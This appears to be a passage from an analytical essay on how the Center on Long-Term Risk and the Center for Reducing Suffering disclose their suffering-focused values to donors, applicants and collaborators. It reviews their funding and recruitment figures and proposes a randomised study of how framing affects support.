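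| CLR's appeal, 2025 | Addressing worst-case AI risks in order to reduce s-risks | Nothing | None |
| CLR's introduction, 2026 | Addressing worst-case AI risks | The primary focus is reducing involuntary suffering | None, but a commitment to cooperation |
| CRS's introduction and 2025 appeal | A future with less suffering, especially the most intense | Developing suffering-focused ethics is part of the work | Cooperate on preventing the worst outcomes |

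EAF was unusually candid in 2019 when it advised donors who didn't accept its reasons to support someone else, for example through a donor lottery, in which people pool their money and a randomly chosen winner decides where it goes. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) did not repeat that suggestion in 2022, but it gave a reason that donors worried about extinction would recognise as important. It said donors might support CLR if they thought the future's expected value was too low to justify prioritising extinction prevention over improving the quality of the future.

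In its much shorter 2025 appeal, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) asked for $400,000 without mentioning suffering-focused ethics or explaining what an s-risk is. Its website still states those ethics on the *About us* page. The mission statement there refers only to "harm on an unprecedented scale", but the statement of values that follows, under the second heading, describes reducing involuntary suffering as CLR's primary ethical focus. It also says, in effect, that large amounts of happiness cannot easily outweigh extreme suffering, and commits CLR to value pluralism and cooperation.

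The Center on Long-Term Risk's website menu also appears to have changed. In 2025 it had a "Fundamentals" heading with a link to *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics*. A 2026 version has no such heading and lists the two current research agendas under "Research". Visitors therefore have one less prompt to ask about the moral case, but it would be a mistake to infer a motive. The change also removed two introductions to s-risks that were under the same heading, so it did not single out ethics, and organisations rearrange their websites for many reasons.

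The legal purposes of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) are even less informative. CLR says its constitution commits it to advancing education, primarily about emerging technologies such as AI, and to other charitable purposes that its trustees may choose. It does not list suffering among these purposes. But few donors read a charity's constitution to learn its philosophy, and CLR refers them to another page for that.

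By contrast, the Center for Reducing Suffering's (CRS) *About us* begins with the belief that suffering matters equally whoever experiences it and whenever it occurs. It then describes two lines of research, developing suffering-focused ethics and working out how best to reduce suffering in practice. *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025) lists both as work that donations would support, along with the publication of a new book by Magnus Vinding. But *About us* doesn't explain what CRS's values imply for efforts to prevent extinction. A donor who cares about both reducing suffering and preventing extinction would learn more on that point from CLR's 2022 appeal, even though CRS is more open about its ethics in general.

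### Four people with different claims

Someone deciding whether to fund s-risk work or extinction prevention has a strong claim to know how the organisation asking for their money ranks the two. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that 100 people donate after reading CLR's 2025 appeal, and 20 of them would have chosen an extinction charity if they had also read CLR's statement of values. Leaving the ranking out of the appeal makes no difference to the other 80. Whether it conceals anything from the 20 depends on how easily they could have found out. Someone about to give $50,000 will probably look at the rest of the website, but someone giving $20 may not, and may not know there is anything to look for.

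One sentence in the appeal would settle the matter: "We give extra weight to suffering, so if your main aim is to help humanity survive, another organisation will probably suit you better." CLR might lose 20 donations, but people would not have made those donations if they had understood the choice.

CLR's unpublished research raises a different problem, because donors cannot judge work they cannot read. In 2022 the center said it left much of its research unpublished because it thought drawing more attention to s-risks could be harmful. It admitted that this made an informative public review of its progress difficult. Telling donors that research was missing was still much better than hiding the fact, because they could then ask to see more or give less.

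A job applicant may need to know even more than a donor. An engineer who applies to study AI personas could do the work well without sharing CLR's ethics. But she might turn the job down if she learned that much of her research would stay private, since her next employer will want to see publications. In 2019 she would also have wanted to know that EAF's guidelines covered personal blogs and social media, and an applicant today would want to ask what rules apply now. An employer that wants to influence what people write in their own time should tell them before they accept the job, whether or not its rules are binding.

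A research collaborator has a narrower claim to know CLR's motives. Someone who helps to run an experiment on spiteful AI can check the data whatever those motives are, and can look CLR up before agreeing to take part. The motives matter more when the collaborators decide what to study next or how to describe the work. Event names can also make a small difference. EAF called its 2019 workshops in Berlin and near London "S-risk research workshop", but called the one in California for researchers from leading AI laboratories "Preventing disvalue from AI". "Disvalue" means badness, and could include extinction. That title is fine if the invitation or the first session explained which kind of badness the hosts had in mind. A researcher deciding whether to give up a weekend has some claim to know that, though a much weaker one than someone deciding whether to change career.

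Casual readers have the weakest claim to know the author's values. A person who spends five minutes on an introduction to s-risks is mainly deciding whether to read another page. The author can define the term, give an example and leave out negative utilitarianism, as an introduction to vaccines can leave out the author's views on health insurance. But if the introduction ends with a donation button, the reader becomes a potential donor and needs to be told more. The simplest solution is to state those values on the page the button links to.

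### Would two organisations be better?

Some of these difficulties arise because one organisation is trying both to work with researchers who have other values and to defend its own. Splitting these jobs between two organisations could make both easier. Staff at a research organisation could talk to an AI company about bargaining without first debating whether happiness can outweigh torture. Writers at a separate organisation could defend suffering-focused ethics in detail without embarrassing the researchers' partners.

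CLR and CRS have divided the work only partly along these lines. Baumann introduced CRS as a "longtermist research organisation" concerned with severe suffering, and it studies s-risks as well as ethics. CLR still states its moral views. Baumann was also one of CLR's trustees at the end of 2021, which CLR disclosed on its transparency page. A shared trustee may help two small organisations avoid duplicating each other's work.

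Separation could leave the moral side short of money. CRS says it depends entirely on individual donors and that $200,000 would pay for the equivalent of three full-time staff. CLR has had support from several institutions, including Open Philanthropy. If large funders prefer technical research, the public case for suffering-focused ethics may depend on a few committed individuals, while its critics have the support of universities. That would make it harder to decide which side is right. Yet one organisation doing both jobs might face stronger pressure, because its researchers' salaries could depend on a funder who disliked its philosophers' essays.

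On balance, separate organisations seem better, provided the research organisation doesn't rely on the other to explain its views. Two groups concerned about suffering can still give it very different weights. If CLR had to choose between a project that slightly reduced s-risks and one that made human survival more likely, its donors would need to know which it would choose, and they couldn't learn that from an essay by CRS.

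## Judging whether acceptance widened

EAF limited what it said about its values partly because it hoped this would lead more people to take s-risks seriously. But people can accept a subject in at least four ways. An AI researcher may attend a workshop or comment on a draft, which gives advocates access. A foundation may give money. A student may make s-risks the main purpose of her career. And someone may come to agree with the values behind the work.

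Advocates can gain access and funding without anyone new making s-risks a priority or changing their mind about ethics. For example, a researcher at an AI company might like a paper on bargaining, and a foundation that fears wars between AI systems might pay for another. This result is especially likely when a framing leaves out the values behind the work, because people can like the work without considering them. That may be enough for an organisation that only wants AI companies to use safer bargaining methods, but it is a problem for one that will need new staff who choose projects by their effect on s-risks.

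Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left the Center on Long-Term Risk for OpenAI, wrote a testimonial for the center's 2022 appeal. He called AI cooperation and s-risk reduction a high priority "almost regardless of your values / ethical views".

### What EAF and CLR reported

The table collects figures that EAF and CLR published about themselves. Their annual reviews do not measure agreement with their values, so the table has no column for it.

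| Year | Access to researchers | Money | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 21 researchers at the May workshop; comments on 80,000 Hours material and Toby Ord's book | Budget for 2020: $994,000 | 13 people received career advice |
| 2020 | Talks at seven organisations, including OpenAI | Budget for 2021: $1.83 million | 67 applications for the first summer fellowship; 11 offers |
| 2021 | A paper at two workshops of a leading machine-learning conference | About $1.24 million from one new funder | About 30 people on introductory courses; 14 summer fellows |
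| 2022 | Little engagement with its main series of posts on AI conflict | Income of £3.38 million since July 2021 | 14 people on introductory courses; 9 summer fellows; growth "modest" |
| 2023 | A joint paper with outside researchers on cooperation between language models | Income of £3.04 million | 24 people on an introductory course; 10 summer fellows; progress "slow" |
| 2024 | Drafts shared with individual outside researchers | Income of £2.31 million | 23 people on an introductory course; 10 summer fellows |
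| 2025 | Follow-up research by OpenAI, Anthropic and others | Appeal for $400,000 | Record fellowship applications, number not given; 4 fellows |

The evidence of access is fairly good. Participants in the 2019 workshop estimated that it was about four times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. When the pandemic prevented further workshops, the Center on Long-Term Risk gave talks instead, including at OpenAI, Open Philanthropy and four university research centres. Many AI safety researchers later took up the work on emergent misalignment, but they could do so without any interest in s-risks.

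The comments on other people's writing are harder to assess. Vollmer and colleagues said that EAF gave this feedback so that texts by people with different values would reflect suffering-focused concerns. EAF cited the 80,000 Hours job board and edits to the article "The Long-Term Future" as signs of progress. Beckstead also suggested that anyone writing a foundational work on longtermism consider asking someone familiar with s-risks, such as Vollmer or Gloor, for comments. This shows that influential authors were willing to listen, but finding out how much they changed their texts would require comparing the drafts with the published versions.

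Even a friendly reader could support CLR's aim and doubt its research. Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in another of the 2022 testimonials that he was glad somebody was doing CLR's job. He also thought CLR spent effort on "obvious dead-ends" and had only occasionally made small amounts of progress he could recognise. CLR chose the testimonials for a fundraising appeal, so they probably aren't typical of outsiders' views, though to its credit it included this one.

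### Where the money came from

The Charity Commission's *Financial history* shows CLR's income falling from £3.38 million to £2.31 million between 2022 and 2024. This is not clear evidence of decline, because the first figure covers almost 18 months and the totals don't reflect a change in who was giving.

Charities have to disclose income from related parties, meaning people and organisations closely connected with them. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual report and financial statements* (2023) shows that related parties gave £2.73 million, or 81 per cent of the charity's income, from July 2021 to December 2022, and £1.63 million, or 54 per cent, in 2023. Their share fell to 20 per cent in 2024, according to the *Annual report and financial statements* (2024). Income from everyone else rose from about £0.64 million in the first period to £1.41 million in 2023 and £1.84 million in 2024.

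This is the best evidence that financial support for CLR widened, but it has two weaknesses. The board's chair left in July 2023, and a funder connected with CLR only through a trustee would stop counting as a related party once that trustee left. EAF was also winding up in 2024 and passed donations on to CLR, so some of CLR's income that year may have come from older gifts.

The Center on Long-Term Risk probably had few funders. Grants made up 92 per cent of its donated income in 2024 and nearly all of it in 2023, although some grants may have passed on gifts from individuals. It now names four institutional donors: Macroscopic Ventures, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Community Foundation Ireland. A few well-informed grantmakers can keep an organisation going for years even if few other people have heard of its cause.

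Spending is an even worse guide, because it can rise without growth in s-risk research. CLR's spending rose by about £348,000 in 2024, although it spent £80,000 less on staff than in the previous year. It was leaving its London office, and rent, maintenance and a provision for returning the premises in good condition cost £276,000 more.

### How many people made s-risks their priority

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)'s courses and fellowships did not grow steadily. The introductory courses drew about 30 people in 2021 and 23 in 2024, and the number of summer fellows fell from 14 in 2021 to 4 in 2025. But these figures depend on how many people CLR could teach as well as how many wanted to come. CLR says it deliberately kept the 2025 group small to maintain the quality of mentoring and a high standard for admission.

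Applications would be a better measure of demand, but these reviews give a number only for 2020. The "record applications" in 2025 could have exceeded the previous high by one or by several hundred. Many applicants may have wanted a way into AI safety. The fellowship offers a mentor, a stipend and, increasingly, experiments on language models, so it would appeal to someone with no particular interest in s-risks.

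Former fellows of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) have gone on to organisations such as Redwood Research and Rethink Priorities. CLR counted this as a contribution to longtermism in general, and it may well have been one, but it doesn't show that the fellows made s-risks their priority. CLR appears to have noticed this. Its *CLR Summer Research Fellowship 2026* (2026) was mainly for people "seriously considering transitioning to s-risk research", and warned that applicants with other motives would probably face a higher bar.

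The fullest assessment is from 2022, when the Center on Long-Term Risk had individual contact with over 150 people who might contribute to its mission. It thought perhaps five to ten of them, at most about 7 per cent, could become really valuable members of its community. It called growth "modest" and explained that its "outreach tools are limited" because it was careful in how it communicated about s-risks. It expected growth to stagnate at a low rate unless it did more to reach large numbers of effective altruists.

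CLR therefore believed that its restraint was limiting recruitment. It had no comparison to test this, and a shortage of community-building staff may also have limited recruitment. CLR was cautious partly because of the 2019 advice on pessimism, but also because it thought that drawing attention to s-risks could itself be harmful. Still, an organisation has little reason to exaggerate the drawbacks of its own policy, so CLR's judgement deserves some weight.

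A year later Clifton, by then CLR's executive director, described progress on community building as "slow" and blamed staff departures and uncertain funding. Careful communication, which he didn't mention, could also have contributed, but an outsider can't tell how much of the slow growth each explanation accounts for.

### The more openly value-led comparison

The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) talks more freely about suffering-focused ethics, so it offers a rough comparison. At the end of 2023, CRS was trying to raise $100,000. Two years later its target was $200,000. CRS said the first half would keep its key staff and the second would let it expand its fellowship and other work. It had also opened applications for a second round of its introductory fellowship, launched a weekly newsletter and enlarged its team.

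Doubling the target shows that CRS is ambitious and perhaps confident in its donors, not that its income grew. The difference in scale from CLR is clearer, since $200,000 is about £150,000 by CRS's own conversion, or roughly 6 per cent of what CLR spent in 2024.

Factors other than candour about values could help explain why CRS's budget is 94 per cent smaller than CLR's. CLR's predecessor started seven years before CRS, and CLR has had a closely affiliated funder. Experiments on language models also cost more than essays. Isolating the effect of candour would require comparing two organisations that did the same work and had the same ties to funders.

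CRS's openness has not shut it out of mainstream discussion. In 2023 Baumann appeared on the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI and other global dangers, and CRS attended three effective altruism conferences. On the EA Forum's *S-risk* page, Baumann's 2022 announcement of his book has 294 points from readers' votes, while CLR's beginner's guide, posted a year later, has 130. The gap is weak evidence about framing, because the announcement of a free book may attract congratulatory votes that a link to an article does not. But an s-risk book by a CRS co-founder could evidently get a warm reception from effective altruists.

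### How 80,000 Hours presents s-risks now

80,000 Hours, the first guide that many people read when they want to do good with their careers, endorsed Beckstead's guidelines. According to EA Forum's *S-risk* page, 80,000 Hours rated s-risks a "potential highest priority area" in 2022, meaning that they might turn out to be a top global problem after more investigation. In a profile that was online in October 2025, it rated them "sometimes recommended". In July 2026, its menu listed them under "emerging priorities", with space governance and the moral status of digital minds, while its "core problems" included loss of control over AI, factory farming and climate change.

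It is unclear whether this was a promotion or a demotion, because 80,000 Hours changed its categories as well as the label. Throughout, it has treated s-risks as a serious subject that ranks below its main priorities. That is real acceptance for an idea that began with a few volunteers. But the same profile estimates that fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on s-risks, and CLR alone had an average of 17 staff in 2024.

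The profile is close to what Beckstead asked longtermists to write. It begins with dictatorship, animals and digital minds, describes research on s-risks as neglected, and directs readers to both CLR and CRS. Only its description of CRS's research mentions moral views that give s-risks extra weight. A reader could finish it well informed about the dangers without knowing why CLR and 80,000 Hours rank them differently.

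80,000 Hours justifies its own ranking with a guess that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction itself. That guess is partly a forecast, but it also depends on which outcomes one considers worse than extinction. Two people who weigh happiness against suffering differently could agree on the probability of every possible future and still disagree about how likely the future is to be worse than extinction.

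The EA Forum lists "s-risk" as a subtopic of "existential risk", as Daniel did in his 2017 talk. His way of making the subject familiar has therefore lasted, although many people who use the classification may never have considered the moral case that went with it.

### The missing evaluation

EAF had promised to reassess the guidelines at the end of 2020. The Center on Long-Term Risk postponed this, saying it would evaluate the guidelines' effects as part of a review of several decisions about how to spread its ideas. It didn't complete the evaluation in 2021 either. After talking to staff at Open Philanthropy, it extended its commitment to the guidelines until at least the end of 2022. It admitted that it couldn't give the project the resources it had wanted to, and planned a more thorough effort in 2022.

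There seems to be no public record of what happened next. CLR's reviews of 2022, 2023 and 2025 and its trustees' reports for 2023 and 2024 contain no results and no decision to renew or end the guidelines. The commitment may have lapsed, or CLR may have kept following it without saying so.

CLR published a beginner's guide to s-risks in 2023, and its 2026 fellowship advertisement begins with the aim of reducing suffering in the long-term future. Neither shows whether acceptance widened, because both would have been allowed under the guidelines, which encouraged people to write about practical ways of reducing s-risks.

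The most likely explanation for the missing evaluation is that CLR, a small organisation, had more urgent things to do. It was short of money at the end of 2022, and its leadership changed in 2023 and again in 2025. But Vollmer and Torges, two of the guidelines' four authors, were still among its five trustees at the end of 2024, so it still had people who knew about the promise. Writing a paragraph to say whether the guidelines were still in force would have taken very little time.

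A full evaluation would have been difficult by then because EAF doesn't appear to have surveyed anyone's opinion of s-risks before it introduced the guidelines. It could still have asked researchers and funders whether careful communication had affected their willingness to work with CLR, and asked former readers whether they had misunderstood its values. Their answers would have been imperfect evidence, but more useful to other advocates than CLR's budgets.

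### Why the figures can't show what caused the changes

Too much else changed at the same time to tell whether the guidelines widened acceptance. In 2019, EAF moved to London to be nearer other researchers, ran its first series of research workshops, published a technical research agenda and received Open Philanthropy's grant. In 2020, it renamed FRI and gained a new funder. Any of these could have improved its access and finances even without the guidelines.

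Effective altruism also grew, which gave every cause within it a larger audience. Then chatbots made AI a mainstream concern, and far more people started looking for work in AI safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fellowship applications to CLR doubled between 2020 and 2025 while applications to similar AI safety programmes rose fivefold. CLR would have a record number of applications, but its share of interested people would have fallen by more than half.

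The figures were also lower because the pandemic stopped CLR's workshops, the funding shortfall led to budget cuts, and staff who ran the community programmes left. The figures could have been disappointing in those years even with an excellent framing.

In 2022 the Center on Long-Term Risk said that it had not shared a significant majority of its main group's research that year with the intended audiences. If few people responded to the group's ideas, the rest may have disliked the framing, found the arguments weak or never seen the work.

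The satisfaction scores that CLR collected don't solve this problem, because they come only from people who had already decided to apply and leave out anyone the subject alienated before then. People on the 2022 introductory courses gave an average score of 8 out of 10, and summer fellows were even more satisfied.

### A study that could settle it

A randomised experiment would avoid most of these difficulties. Researchers could write four versions of a one-page project description, two calling the project cooperation research and two calling it s-risk research. Under each label, only one version would include a sentence about the authors' values. The researchers would randomly assign each participant to one version, so that differences in the results would reflect the wording rather than the sort of people who read it.

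The researchers would first measure interest by offering participants a call with the project's staff. They could also give each person $10 to divide between an s-risk organisation, a charity that works to prevent extinction, and themselves. These choices would be more informative than asking how interesting the page was, because people who say they are interested often do nothing about it.

Participants would then rate their trust in the authors from 0 to 100. The researchers could test whether participants understood the authors' values by asking whether the authors would rather fund a project that slightly reduced the risk of astronomical suffering or one that made human survival more likely. Someone who had read only about cooperation might reasonably guess wrong.

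Next, participants would read the same full statement of the authors' values, rate their trust again and have a chance to change their earlier choices. A small random group would read an unrelated page instead of the statement, in case people change their answers simply because someone asks twice. The invented numbers below show how the results might look for two groups of 1,000 people.

| | Description without values | Description with values |
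|---|---|---|
| Signed up for a call | 300 | 240 |
| Withdrew after the full statement | 90 | 5 |
| Still signed up | 210 | 235 |

By the end, the more open description would have kept more people, and the organisation that left out the values would have 90 people who might feel misled. An organisation that counted only the first sign-ups would miss this and conclude that leaving out the values worked. But if only 20 of the 300 had withdrawn, 280 would remain, and leaving out the values would have won more support even from people who knew everything.

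The study would need about 860 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 30 versus 24 per cent in the first sign-ups. Recruiting that many is feasible among donors or students of machine learning, but not among the people who matter most to CLR. Even if all 150 of its contacts from 2022 had taken part, split into two groups, the study could reliably have detected only a difference of about 20 percentage points or more. Researchers would have to learn about senior AI scientists mainly from interviews.

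The same study could test whether a framing changes people's values. At the end, researchers would ask participants how much happiness would make up for a given amount of severe suffering, and ask again a month later. If everyone's answers stayed the same, a framing might still have increased interest and donations without increasing agreement.

CLR and CRS could also run a trial with their own fellowships by sending differently worded advertisements to randomly chosen university mailing lists and counting the applications from each. CLR's 2026 application process includes a form that takes as little as five minutes, then one to three hours of written questions, then a paid test of about eight hours. Every applicant could receive the full statement of values straight after the short form. The organisations would then see how many applicants recruited by each wording carried on.

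With only 67 applications, as in 2020, the two organisations could distinguish only a very large difference from chance, so they would probably have to combine several years of results. They could then contact the applicants a year later and ask what they were working on and whether they thought the advertisement had been honest.
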